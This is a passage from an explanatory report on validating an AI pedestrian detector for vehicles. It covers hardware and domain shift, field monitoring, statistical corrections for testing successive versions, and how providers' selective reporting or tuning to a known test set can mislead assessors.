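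A change of hardware can change the test result even if the model is not retrained. AESIA warns that compilers may reorder calculations, reduce numerical precision or round differently, and recommends testing on hardware that exactly matches the final system. Suppose the detector gives one person in the 628 scenes a score of 0.501 on a laboratory computer. On a chip that rounds scores down, as in the earlier example, the score becomes 0.498. The detector then has three misses instead of two and no longer passes.

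The domain can also shift while the system stays the same. Schweighofer and colleagues show mathematically that the average error cannot rise by more than the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any one set of scenes. If 2% of encounters in corner case A now involve a dark rain suit that never appeared before, the distance is at least 2%. If the detector missed everyone in that suit, its miss rate would rise from 0.3% to about 2.3%. The shift may also be harmless, so the manufacturer should test the detector on a labelled sample of the new scenes.

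Someone must first notice the shift. DIN's *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025) covers monitoring for loss of performance that is not due to an attack. The vehicle's bumper switch can also provide a warning. Suppose 1,000 vehicles together encounter corner case A 50,000 times a year, and one miss in 25 activates the switch. At the permitted miss rate of 1%, the switches would activate about 20 times a year. Chance would be a poor explanation for 35 activations, because 35 or more would occur in only about 0.15% of years at that rate. The manufacturer should then suspend its claim for corner case A and investigate, even though the original test was sound.

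AESIA recommends updating the documentation after every relevant modification, retraining or change in the context of use. If the provider can no longer meet a documented guarantee, it should also notify deployers. Under the MISSION KI standard, results apply only to the assessed version and become invalid if the purpose changes, external conditions change materially or the provider significantly modifies the system.

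### Testing updated versions

A manufacturer that releases a new detector every few months has to test each one, and every test is another chance for a bad detector to pass. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to limit the overall risk to 5%.

In fixed sequence testing, the tester uses the full 5% for every version, but only as long as all previous versions have passed. The manufacturer could test version 4.3 with another 628 scenes. The total risk stays at 5% because the first bad version has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, the sequence ends. The method's weakness is that after one failure, no later version can pass, however good it is.

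The fallback procedure divides the 5% among the versions in advance. Suppose the manufacturer assigns 2.5% to the first version, 1.5% to the second and 1% to the third, and allows two misses in each test. The first version needs 720 scenes. If it passes, its 2.5% carries over, so the second version gets 4% and needs 658 scenes. If it fails, the 2.5% is lost, so the second version has only its own 1.5% and needs 786. When the first two versions pass, the third has the full 5% and needs 628 scenes. A manufacturer that expects to need more than one attempt should choose this method before its first test.

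AESIA's guide does not include such a correction in its procedure for assessing robustness. It tells providers to revise and repeat until they reach the robustness goal, which is good advice during development but not for the final test.

### Selective reporting and disclosed test sets

Corrections for repeated tests only work if the assessor knows about every test. A provider that leaves out failed attempts, drops difficult corner cases or switches to a more favourable metric can mislead even if every reported result is accurate. If the manufacturer tests a vehicle on 20 corner cases and it passes 14, the instructions for use should name the other six, because customers may otherwise assume that the vehicle has no known weakness.

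The test logs that Annex IV requires can reveal attempts missing from the signed reports. In one of AESIA's examples, the provider of a system for employee promotions stores every experiment in its version control system, along with the model version tested. The assessor can compare this history with the reports. The assessor can also choose the random number that determines the order of the yards, so that skipping an unfavourable yard leaves a gap in the list.

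Honest teams can also make a test set unreliable by adjusting their system to it. Suppose the developers watch the two videos in which detector 4.2 missed someone and adjust version 4.3 until it finds both people. On the same 628 scenes, version 4.3 has no misses, and the upper bound appears to fall from 0.999% to 0.48%. The true miss rate may not have changed, because the developers fixed the two scenes they had seen. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore want to prevent the development team from inspecting the test data in any way.

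Developers need to see failures to correct them. The manufacturer can release the scenes after each test and draw new ones for the next version. Since each test uses 628 yards, a manufacturer with 2,000 customers could run three tests before reusing a yard. Alternatively, an independent laboratory could keep the scenes secret and report only the number of misses. The laboratory could then reuse the same yards for longer, but not indefinitely, because a developer who submits enough versions can still learn from the scores which changes suit those scenes.
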